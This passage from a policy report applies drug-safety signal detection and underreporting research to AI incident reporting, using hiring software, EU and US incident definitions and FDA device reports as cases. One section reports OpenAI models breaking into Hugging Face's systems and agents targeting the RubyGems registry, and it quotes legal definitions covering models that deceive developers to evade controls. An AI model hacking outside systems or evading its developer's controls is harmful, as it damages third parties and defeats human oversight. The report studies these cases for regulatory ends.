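Results also depend on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Khouri and colleagues repeated the analysis in seven versions, for example using only serious cases or only reports from the United States. About 60% of the pairs were signals in some versions but not others, and only 37 of the 165 real pairs were signals in all seven. Real pairs were typically signals in five versions and false pairs in none, so a regulator could run several versions and give priority to pairs that repeatedly appear as signals.

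Other tests have been less encouraging. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* applied the Information Component and the empirical Bayes method to US reports from 2004 to 2009. A randomly chosen real pair scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Khouri and colleagues suggest that their results were better than earlier US ones because they used a larger database and broader definitions of each reaction.

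The European Medicines Agency says that the choice between the ROR, the Information Component and similar measures has little effect on performance, and that the thresholds matter much more. A low threshold produces more false alarms than staff can easily handle, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. The agency therefore advises each organisation to test its system on its own database and to repeat the test as the database changes. It also notes that statistical signals are less often correct for drugs that have been on the market for a long time.

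### False alarms and publicity

Some false alarms come from the patients' illness. People with diabetes often have kidney problems whatever drugs they take, so reports can link a diabetes drug to kidney injuries it did not cause. This seems to have happened with SGLT2 inhibitors, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025). Early analyses suggested that these drugs raised the risk of acute kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers compared them with suitable alternative drugs instead of with the whole database, and later studies suggested that they may even protect the kidneys. Similarly, a disproportionate number of reports linked statins to the nerve disease ALS, but the US Food and Drug Administration and later studies found no increased risk.

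Hammad and colleagues work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in fewer public alarms about medicines. But their examples rest on other people's studies, and they mainly criticize researchers who publish a high ratio as if it were proof. They cite a review of 100 such publications, 78% of which did not clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparison group.

A narrower comparison group doesn't always help. When Khouri and colleagues compared each drug only with others in its therapeutic area, both kinds of error became more common. They missed 52% of the real pairs and flagged 17% of the false ones. If all the drugs in a group cause the same reaction, none of them stands out.

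Publicity about a particular side effect can also create a signal. If a news story about pancreatitis doubles only the pancreatitis reports for drug A, the ROR rises from 15.3 to 30.6, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Lawsuits, regulators' warnings and social media can have the same effect. If publicity instead doubles reports of every problem with drug A, its row in the table changes from 30 and 970 to 60 and 1,940, and the ROR remains 15.3.

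### Masking

Masking occurs when many reports about one product hide another product's signal. Suppose drug A had only six reports of pancreatitis among its 1,000. Its ROR would be 3.0 with a lower bound of 1.3, enough for a signal. Then 20,000 new reports arrive about another product, and 1,000 of them mention pancreatitis. These go into the row for all other drugs, which now has 1,200 reports with pancreatitis and 117,800 without. Drug A's ROR falls to 0.6 and the signal disappears, though nothing about drug A or its patients has changed.

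*Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) looked for masking in almost 50,000 pairs of drug and reaction, drawn from EudraVigilance and the drug company Pfizer's own database. For each reaction, the researchers removed the product that did the most masking, usually one already known to cause the reaction. In EudraVigilance this revealed 974 additional statistical signals, some of them real. But they concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects reactions that people seldom report. A new AI database would be small at first and dominated by a few widely used products, so masking could be more of a problem there.

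A large number of trivial reports about the same product can hide a signal too. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* found that rejection of transplanted corneas was not reported disproportionately often for AstraZeneca's vaccine, but warned against relying on this result because there was little experience with the method during mass vaccination, when people sent in enormous numbers of reports. If thousands of people report a sore arm, any rare reaction makes up a smaller share of the vaccine's reports.

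Analysts can reduce masking by splitting the data. *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection* (Ferrajolo, 2018) recommends analysing children's reports by age group and leaving out vaccines when studying reactions that people often report after vaccination. The European Medicines Agency found that separate analyses by age or region improved results in large databases, though small ones may have too few reports to split.

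### One year at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 show how much remains after each step. The figures in the *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2025) are much the same as those for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,757,524 | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical summaries produced | 14,307 | 14,555 |
| Potential signals reviewed by the agency | 1,254 | 1,201 |
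| Agency signals that went to the committee | 39 | 33 |
| National authorities' signals that went to the committee | 32 | 27 |
| All signals assessed by the committee | 71 | 60 |
| Changes to product information recommended | 32 | 26 |
| Assessments still open at the end of the year | 25 | 21 |

The statistical summaries list the reactions reported for each substance, and the agency and national authorities screen them every one, three or six months. In 2025 agency staff picked out 1,201 potential signals for detailed review. They closed 894 as unfounded or not worth pursuing, kept watching 99 and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. The remaining 33 went to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, along with 27 from national authorities.

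The committee recommended new product information for 26 of the 60 signals, for example to warn that the cancer drug enzalutamide can distort a blood test for the heart drug digoxin. It considered routine monitoring sufficient for another 12. One signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review of the vaccine.

This works out at one change for every 68,000 reports received in 2025. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because the committee can draw on all the reports since 2001 and 21 assessments were unfinished. However, only 68% of the agency's potential signals came from screening EudraVigilance, while 27% came from scientific literature and 4% from other regulators. Reports from the database were part of the evidence for 85% of the signals the committee assessed.

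The agency also tried having companies look for signals. In a pilot that began in February 2018, companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances and notified the authorities of any signal they considered valid. By December 2025 they had sent 61 notifications, of which the authorities accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one. An amended EU regulation then ended the pilot and the duty to send separate notifications. These figures may miss safety problems that companies raised in other ways, such as in their periodic safety reports, but they are still a bad sign for a system that relies on companies to point out the dangers of their own products.

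### Proposals to adapt drug monitoring to AI

In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran and colleagues develop the idea by borrowing five practices from drug safety: evaluating systems after approval, collecting case reports, standardising data, investigating causes and informing users of known problems.

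The case reports would come from anyone in contact with a system, including patients and nurses. Each report would describe the system's version, the hardware and software around it, how it processed the data, and the events that led to the error. Hospitals now tend to rely on automatic logs, which often lack this context, making errors hard to reproduce.

The cause of a failure may be easier to establish in AI than in medicine. To check whether a drug caused a reaction, a doctor can stop the drug or give it again, which may endanger the patient. An investigator can run an AI system on the same input many times without harming anyone, and can switch off or replace parts to find which one caused the failure. This works only if someone has kept the version that failed, so the version number in a report matters about as much as the batch number of a vaccine.

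*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* treats the term as established and describes what a monitoring plan should contain. Before launch, the operator should record the system's baseline performance, the error level that triggers an alert, who must respond, and when to withdraw the system. If companies filed such plans, a regulator could later ask for the actual error rates and compare them with the limits each company had set.

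These proposals deal with systems in use and the harm they do. None of the five practices that Balendran and colleagues adapt involves searching companies' advance risk assessments for signals. Drug regulators don't do this either. They require companies to submit risk management plans, but a committee reads each plan alongside other evidence about that medicine.

### The same table for AI filings

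To apply the method to AI filings, a regulator could replace the drug with a type of system and the side effect with a stated hazard. Suppose it has 10,000 completed questionnaires like the one planned in the EU, and 500 of them are about hiring software. Age discrimination appears as a hazard in 300 of those 500 and in 950 of the other 9,500.

| | Mentions age discrimination | Does not | All filings |
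|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| All other systems | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

The PRR is 6.0, and the ROR is 13.5 with an interval from 11.2 to 16.3. The two differ this much because the hazard is common, unlike most side effects. This is a strong signal by the rule for drugs, but it shows only that employers mention age discrimination more often than other companies do. Both ratios would be the same if all 500 products treated older applicants fairly. Employers may mention age discrimination more because employment law forbids it, because their lawyers use the same checklist, or because the regulator's own guidance gives it as an example.

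The ratio can also miss real harms. If no employer has thought of career gaps, the cell for hiring software and career gaps contains zero, however many applicants the software wrongly rejects. And if every company in every industry mentions data breaches, the PRR for data breaches is 1 for every type of system, even if one type leaks far more data than the rest. More harm from a drug usually leads to more reports, but the harm an AI system causes can't affect a filing written before the system is used.

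The narrow interval is also misleading because the formula assumes that the 500 employers wrote their filings independently. If most of them copied the relevant paragraph from three vendors, the regulator has something closer to three opinions than 500. Publicity affects these filings as it does drug reports, since a well-known lawsuit about age discrimination would prompt many employers to add that risk to their next assessment.

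Besides, filings don't have the problem that disproportionality works around. Drug regulators compare shares of reports because they don't know how many people took the drug without any trouble. A regulator with compulsory filings hears from companies whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it can report that 60% of employers mention age discrimination. That percentage is easier to understand than an ROR and just as informative about what companies fear.

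The method would be much more useful if the form asked separately about failures the company had observed in testing or in use. Suppose 300 employers use the same ranking software, and 24 of them report having seen it push down applicants with career gaps. Among 1,400 employers using other products, 14 report the same. That is 8% against 1%, with an ROR of 8.6 and an interval from 4.4 to 16.9. This comparison counts observed failures, and both groups use hiring software, so the result doesn't merely reflect employers' general worry about discrimination. The vendor's customers might have checked more carefully than others, but the result would still give investigators a good reason to test the product.

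For this to work, the form would have to record the product and its version, and the regulator would need a suitably detailed list of failures. "Discrimination" would be too broad to reveal the career-gap problem, while free text would split it among entries such as "employment breaks", "returning parents" and "CV gaps". The rule for merging MedDRA terms would work here too. If an employer with one odd case couldn't reasonably choose between two categories, the regulator should count them together. California's agency could not fill in any of these tables from its annual form.

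Filings that contain only predictions could still be useful alongside incident reports, because they record which hazards companies had foreseen. The regulator could also watch for changes over time. If filings from users of one product suddenly mentioned a hazard more often, and no news story or new guidance explained the rise, those users might have noticed something.

A regulator would also have to check how often its flags were right. Drug researchers can do this because they have lists of established side effects. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes one that the European research project PROTECT made by converting the reactions listed for EU-authorised medicines into MedDRA terms. An AI regulator would need a similar list of confirmed failures, each with the product and the date of discovery. It could then run its method on older filings and count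 how many failures it would have caught early or missed, and how many harmless products its staff would have had to investigate.

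## Underreporting: what is missing from the files

Underreporting is the share of reportable events or required filings that never reaches the regulator. In drug safety it is usually well above half. Regulators can still sometimes detect a dangerous drug, because they compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular side effect, and that share can stay the same even when most reports are missing. An AI regulator will probably miss whole companies as well as single events. New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023, and nobody can say how many of the employers that have published nothing are breaking the law.

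### How much drug regulators miss

To estimate underreporting, researchers need a fuller count than the regulator has. They search intensively for adverse drug reactions in one setting, such as a hospital, and check how many of them anyone reported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the rates lay between 82% and 98%.

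Serious reactions often go unreported too. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. In another 19 studies, each of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) divided the number of reports about each drug in the FDA's database by an estimate of how much patients used it, then compared the result with the rate expected from drug labels and published research. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the database held between about 0.01% and 44% of the expected events, depending on the event. For drugs whose effective dose is close to a toxic one, the range was 20% to more than 100%. A figure above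 100% means that some of the estimates must be wrong or that the database contains extra reports, so the percentages are rough. But only an enormous error could explain a range as wide as the one for statins. Because reporting varies so much between events, a regulator can't correct its counts by assuming that 94% of every kind of event is missing and multiplying by 17.

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why clinicians don't report. Ignorance, including the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies, and lack of time or interest in 85%. Within those studies, an average of about a third of respondents gave each of these reasons. Fear of a lawsuit appeared in 29% of the studies. Training helps, but its effect fades. The team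 found little change since its previous review in 2009. In one survey, only 16% of those asked replied, and people who ignore surveys may also ignore reporting forms.

Patients give similar reasons. Many don't know they can report a reaction themselves, while others assume the reaction is already known or that reporting it is their doctor's job.

Some of these obstacles will be worse for AI. A doctor usually sees the sick patient in person, but a recruiter never meets the applicants the software ranked last. Fear of lawsuits probably also matters more for employers than for doctors, because a doctor reports on someone else's product, while an employer that reports its own hiring software may be giving evidence to people who could sue it.

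### When missing reports change the result

Suppose several ranking products cause 42,000 harmful events in a year, 2,000 of them involving product A. People report 10% of most kinds of events. Applicants rarely notice when a career gap has counted against them, so people report those events only a fifth as often. Product A's clumsy complaint form halves the reporting of all harmful events involving that product.

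| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, career gaps | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Product A, other harms | 1,400 | 5% | 70 |
| Other products, career gaps | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Other products, other harms | 38,000 | 10% | 3,800 |

More than 90% of the events are missing, but the reporting odds ratio (ROR), the measure of disproportionality used for drugs, is the same as it would be with complete data:

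From all events: (600 × 38,000) ÷ (1,400 × 2,000) ≈ 8.1

From reports: (6 × 3,800) ÷ (70 × 40) ≈ 8.1

The clumsy form halves both of product A's numbers, one above the division sign and one below it, so its effect cancels. The low reporting of career gaps cancels in the same way. In general, the ROR from reports equals the ROR from all events multiplied by this fraction of the four reporting rates:

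(1% × 10%) ÷ (5% × 2%) = 1

The fraction is 1 if reporting depends only on the product and, separately, on the type of harm. It changes if something affects the reporting of one combination of product and harm. Suppose product A shows recruiters only the top 50 applicants, so they hardly ever see the people with career gaps whom it has moved down the ranking. If this halves the reporting of that combination, three reports remain instead of six and the ROR falls to 4.1. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 13.5, so it is still a statistical signal by the usual rule for drugs. With one report fewer, the combination would no longer count as a signal, because the rule requires at least three.

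The 2017 US study found that reporting varies considerably with both the drug and the event. Underreporting cancels out only if these two effects are independent, and the study's ranges don't show whether they are. An AI regulator would have no better reason to assume independence.

The counts are too low even when the ROR is right. In the table, the regulator has 46 reports of career-gap problems, but 2,600 occurred. The regulator couldn't calculate the rate of harm even if it knew how many applicants the software ranked, because most of the harms would still be missing from its count.

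Rare harms can also be missed by chance. If a drug causes 30 cases of pancreatitis and each has a 6% chance of being reported, the regulator can expect about two reports. It has only about a 27% chance of receiving the three or more reports that the usual rule requires, and a 16% chance of receiving none. At the same rate, a harm with 3,000 cases would still produce about 180 reports. Heavy underreporting that affects all harms equally therefore mainly delays or prevents the discovery of uncommon harms, and of any harm from products that few people use.

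### Legal definitions of an incident

An event can also be missing because the law doesn't require anyone to report it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines by four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition leaves out near misses.

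The career-gap problem could count as a breach of fundamental rights if it amounted to sex discrimination, since many people with career gaps are mothers. But somebody at the company would first have to conclude that the ranking broke the law, so a vendor whose lawyers think it is defensible would report nothing.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful models, uses the narrower term "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

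- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. Hiring discrimination could never qualify, and neither would many events that a regulator of frontier models would want to know about. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* points out that if a foreign state stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it. The reports also contain little detail. A developer must briefly describe what happened and when, explain why the law covers it and state whether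 the model was in internal use. The state can't require a follow-up.

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much reporting depends on how a company reads the definition. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about that event (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). Independent security researchers made it public in September. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

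OpenAI may not have had to report either event. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) explains that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, and the Hugging Face attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. The attack probably still fell within the Act because it also involved a model that OpenAI released to the public that month. If only internal models had been involved, the duty to report would have been even more doubtful. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations,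 and that it is unclear whether the Act covers such cases.

While the definition is this uncertain, the number of reports a developer files depends more on how its lawyers interpret the definition than on how its models behave. A developer that reported both kinds of event would appear to have twice as many incidents as one that reported only the worst. The AI Office learned of the RubyGems event anyway, but only because outsiders investigated. An unreported incident affecting applicants to a supermarket chain is less likely to be discovered, because they have no security researchers working for them.

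Most proposals to fix the definitions would replace judgments with observable events. LawAI wants California to require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, or someone steals unreleased weights, even if no harm follows. The duty would cover all of a developer's models, including those that needed less computing power than the law's current threshold. The state could add categories without new legislation. Bastians and Herbosch ask the AI Office to confirm that attacks by a model count as serious incidents, and to cover near misses that reveal a material increase in the most severe risks. For hiring software, an equivalent trigger might be a measured gap in selection rates above a fixed size, which a company could check without deciding whether it had broken the law.

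### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires something close to that measurement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on their website and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

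For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices to candidates in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about supermarkets or warehouses.

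The 95% of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no audit on its website because it doesn't use such a tool, doesn't know about the law, is still looking for an auditor or has decided that its tool is exempt. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or outweigh other factors, so two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give to the score. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

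Later searches found more audits but did not solve the problem. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved them.

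The published audits are also unlikely to be typical. Of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance*, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a clear motive to withhold bad results, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the maximum fine for not publishing, which is $547,500 a year.

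This kind of loss distorts an ROR because whether a filing is missing depends on what it would have shown about the product. If employers withhold the audits with low ratios, a comparison of the published ones will make the worst tools look much like the rest.

The audits themselves are also missing data. Gerchick and colleagues found that many applicants had not stated their sex or race, and that some tools with acceptable ratios might fall below 0.8 if the audit could include these people. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. In the worst case, all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, and the true ratio would be 0.64. The published audit doesn't contain the data needed to rule this out.

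The city department that enforces the law did little to fill these gaps. New York's State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Neither review covered employers that had published no audit.

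The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the state's auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to improve call routing. But a rejected applicant who received no notice doesn't know a tool was involved, so complaints will probably remain rare even if every call gets through.

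California could have the same problem, because its privacy agency can't distinguish between a business that has no hiring software and one that considers its software exempt.

### Remedies and their costs

To make missing filings easier to interpret, regulators could require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether software ranks or rejects any of its applicants, and to name the product. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the rule, whatever software it used. The question should be factual, because an employer can too easily defend a wrong answer about whether its tool is legally exempt. Thousands of businesses with nothing to report would have to file, but a single question on an existing form would add little work.

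For incidents, Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting users and others report anything else voluntarily. The list could grow once the regulator had learned to handle the reports. A short list would keep the early reports comparable, but it would miss the career-gap problem unless it included discrimination. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and a duty to report may discourage them from looking. LawAI therefore wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to keep the evidence for five years.

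Aviation regulators encourage reports by protecting the people who make them. Pilots and others can voluntarily report safety incidents and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In return, Gailmard and colleagues write, they receive protection from civil liability and from FAA enforcement, including the suspension of a pilot's certificate. The public sees only anonymised reports.

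Protection would probably help less with AI. US clinicians who voluntarily report drug reactions already have a liability shield, but the database still misses most of the expected events. Ignorance and lack of time are more common obstacles for clinicians than fear of lawsuits. Employers and AI developers have more to fear, so protection might matter more to them, but it would also have greater drawbacks. If the supermarket chain could avoid all liability by reporting its software, the applicants it had wrongly rejected would lose their claim to compensation. A regulator could instead reduce its own fines for companies that report promptly, without changing the applicants' rights. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a milder approach for the EU, with the AI Office treating developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focusing on monitoring rather than sanctions.

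Near-miss reports could reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. Other high-risk industries collect them routinely, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely used system does so for AI. In the hiring example, the regulator would hear about the recruiter who noticed the career-gap problem before any refusals went out. Companies can report near misses more candidly because there is no victim to sue. However, a chain that checks its rankings every week will find more near misses than one that never checks. If a regulator treated the number of near misses as a measure of danger, it would punish the more careful company and soon receive fewer reports.

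Penalties for not reporting work only if a company thinks the regulator might find out. New York City's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter an employer that expects nobody to check. Random inspections would make the fines a more credible threat. The regulator would need the power to demand records, a power LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to have for AI incidents.

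Heavy penalties and vague duties can also produce too many reports. A cautious company will report anything that might conceivably count, and Gailmard and colleagues warn that poor or trivial reports can overwhelm an agency. Such reports can also hide a signal, as with vaccines. In the earlier table, product A had six reports about career gaps and 70 about other harms. If its vendor began to report every minor glitch and the 70 rose to 140, the ROR would fall from 8.1 to 4.1, as it did when half of the career-gap reports were missing. A separate category for minor events would let analysts leave them out of the comparison.

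An AI regulator could also measure underreporting, as drug researchers do. It could choose 30 employers at random, examine a month of their rejected applications for problems and check how many were already in its files. Repeating this for several products and types of harm would show whether the reporting rates cancel in the ROR or distort it. The inspections would take a lot of staff time, and the employers would have to keep the rejected applications and the software's rankings.

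## What medical device reports show about AI failures

Medical devices offer the closest existing test of whether a regulator can find AI failures in filed reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised just over 1,500 devices that use AI, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* The makers of these devices must report certain failures. Researchers have searched these reports several times and found few that clearly describe an error by the AI, and many with too little detail to tell whether the AI made one.

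### Who must report, and what the form asks

A manufacturer must file a report when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and hospitals must also file reports, but hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Manufacturers file more than 95% of reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

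The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which the FDA moved to replace in 2026. Reporters name the device and its maker, give the date and place of the event and their own occupation, and describe what happened. They also classify the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction. Codes then record the type of problem. The international version of these codes has 27 broad categories, one of which covers all computer software.

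The form has no box for whether the device uses AI, so researchers have to decide which reports to read. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (2021) looked only at product codes for software that is a medical device in its own right. It found 215 reports from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. Later studies started from lists of AI devices and searched for reports on each one.

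### What researchers found in the files

*From model failure to system harm* (2026), a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. The analysts searched MAUDE for 508 devices taken from published lists and kept only the reports on devices whose documents confirmed that they used machine learning. The reports dated from 2015 to October 2021 and concerned 25 devices, with 184 of the reports about a single mammography machine.

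Most of the 266 reports described problems that could have occurred in a device without AI. In 82%, the device had trouble capturing data, usually because of a mechanical fault such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Only 25 reports, or 9%, mainly concerned an error in the algorithm. Another 18 concerned mistakes in how people used the device. Patients were harmed in 10 of those 18, compared with 33 of the other 248. Five people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor can detect an irregular heartbeat but not a heart attack, and the manufacturer attributed these events to user error, so a regulator interested only in faulty algorithms would have set them aside.

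A 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined more directly whether the AI had contributed to the reported problems. Its reviewers read 429 reports about AI devices and judged 108, about a quarter, to be potentially related to the AI. Another 148, or 34.5%, contained too little information for them to tell.

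Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. They classed 91% as malfunctions, following the reporters' own labels. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a smartphone app, account for 63% of the reports. The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but this doesn't fit its own breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types account for 82%.

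The two collections of reports have little in common, partly because the researchers counted different devices as AI. The study of 266 reports excluded blood glucose meters because the approval documents gave no sign that the meters themselves used machine learning. Babic and colleagues included a glucose monitor, which supplied 275 of their 943 reports. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if its form let companies decide what counts as AI.

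Many of the reports in the larger collection are also incomplete. None of the 943 gives the location of the event. The date is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers can't always fill these gaps. In one case the user of a glucose monitor refused to help the company investigate, and in another the user never replied.

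The labels are unreliable too. Both deaths in the collection involved the glucose monitor, but the reports indicate that the device was not the cause. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and the software had worked properly. Babic and colleagues want someone independent to investigate serious cases before the company files the report. That would improve the labels but delay the reports, and a regulator looking for early warnings might prefer a quick report that the company can correct later.

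The number of reports also doesn't show how dangerous a device is. Some of the glucose monitor's reports came from people who had used expired test strips, and its maker may report problems more diligently than other makers do. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

### Reports and recalls

Researchers can check the reports against recalls, in which manufacturers withdraw or correct devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half of those within about 15 months of authorisation.

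Only 52 of the 903 devices had a matching report in MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found a similar share, with reports for 36 of 691 devices. In both studies, about 95% of AI devices had no report. These devices may be safe or rarely used, or their failures may go unnoticed.

Manufacturers recalled 27% of the devices with a report (14 of 52), but only 3% of those without one (29 of 851). Yet those 29 make up two thirds of all the recalled devices, so a regulator relying on MAUDE alone would have had no warning about most of them. Safety notices that manufacturers had issued in Europe covered another seven. These figures could understate or overstate how much warning MAUDE gives. The researchers matched reports by device and manufacturer names, which can miss some, but they also counted reports that arrived after a recall,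 which are no use as a warning.

Vague reports may deserve more attention than they usually get. Eighteen devices had a report or safety notice coded as having insufficient information, and manufacturers recalled nine of them. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that such devices had about three times the risk of recall, though with so few devices the plausible range was 0.9 to 13 times. A regulator that discarded every report too vague to classify might lose some of its more useful warnings.

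The study also bears on whether information from before a product's launch can help predict later failures. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those that had one. Other differences between the devices seem to explain much of this gap. For a typical device with no reported problems, the adjusted risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. This is weak evidence, but a regulator could collect the same information with one question about whether anyone has tested the system in the setting where people will use it.

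### Failures that no single case reveals

The reporting rules are written for devices that break and visibly hurt somebody, or nearly do. AI can fail without breaking or visibly hurting anyone. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells a patient he has an 80% chance of a disease. If he turns out to be healthy, the software may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. The doctors of the 70 healthy patients would still have had no malfunction to report.

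A gradual decline in accuracy is just as hard to see from inside one hospital. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same software to detect a disease, and each has 50 patients with the disease a month. At first the software misses 10% of them, or five patients per hospital. Two years later it misses 14%, or seven. No hospital would notice, since the number could easily vary by two from month to month. But across all 200 hospitals, the software now misses 1,400 patients a month instead of 1,000, an increase too large to be due to chance.

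Such a decline can have two causes. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer changes, for example because a new illness produces the same symptoms as the one the software looks for. In covariate shift, that relationship stays the same but the patients are different, for example when software was developed on obese young men and a hospital uses it on older men of normal weight. The software hasn't broken in either case, and MAUDE has no category for concept drift or covariate shift.

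Software that works worse for one group poses a similar problem. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and therefore raises more false alarms for pale patients. Every detector raises some false alarms, so a doctor who sees one would not notice the pattern without comparing many patients with different skin tones. The career-gap problem in hiring is of this kind.

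Some failures don't produce an error that anyone could report. If doctors find a tool useless, they may stop looking at it. The manufacturer then hears no complaints, and the regulator might take that as a good sign.

### The sepsis model

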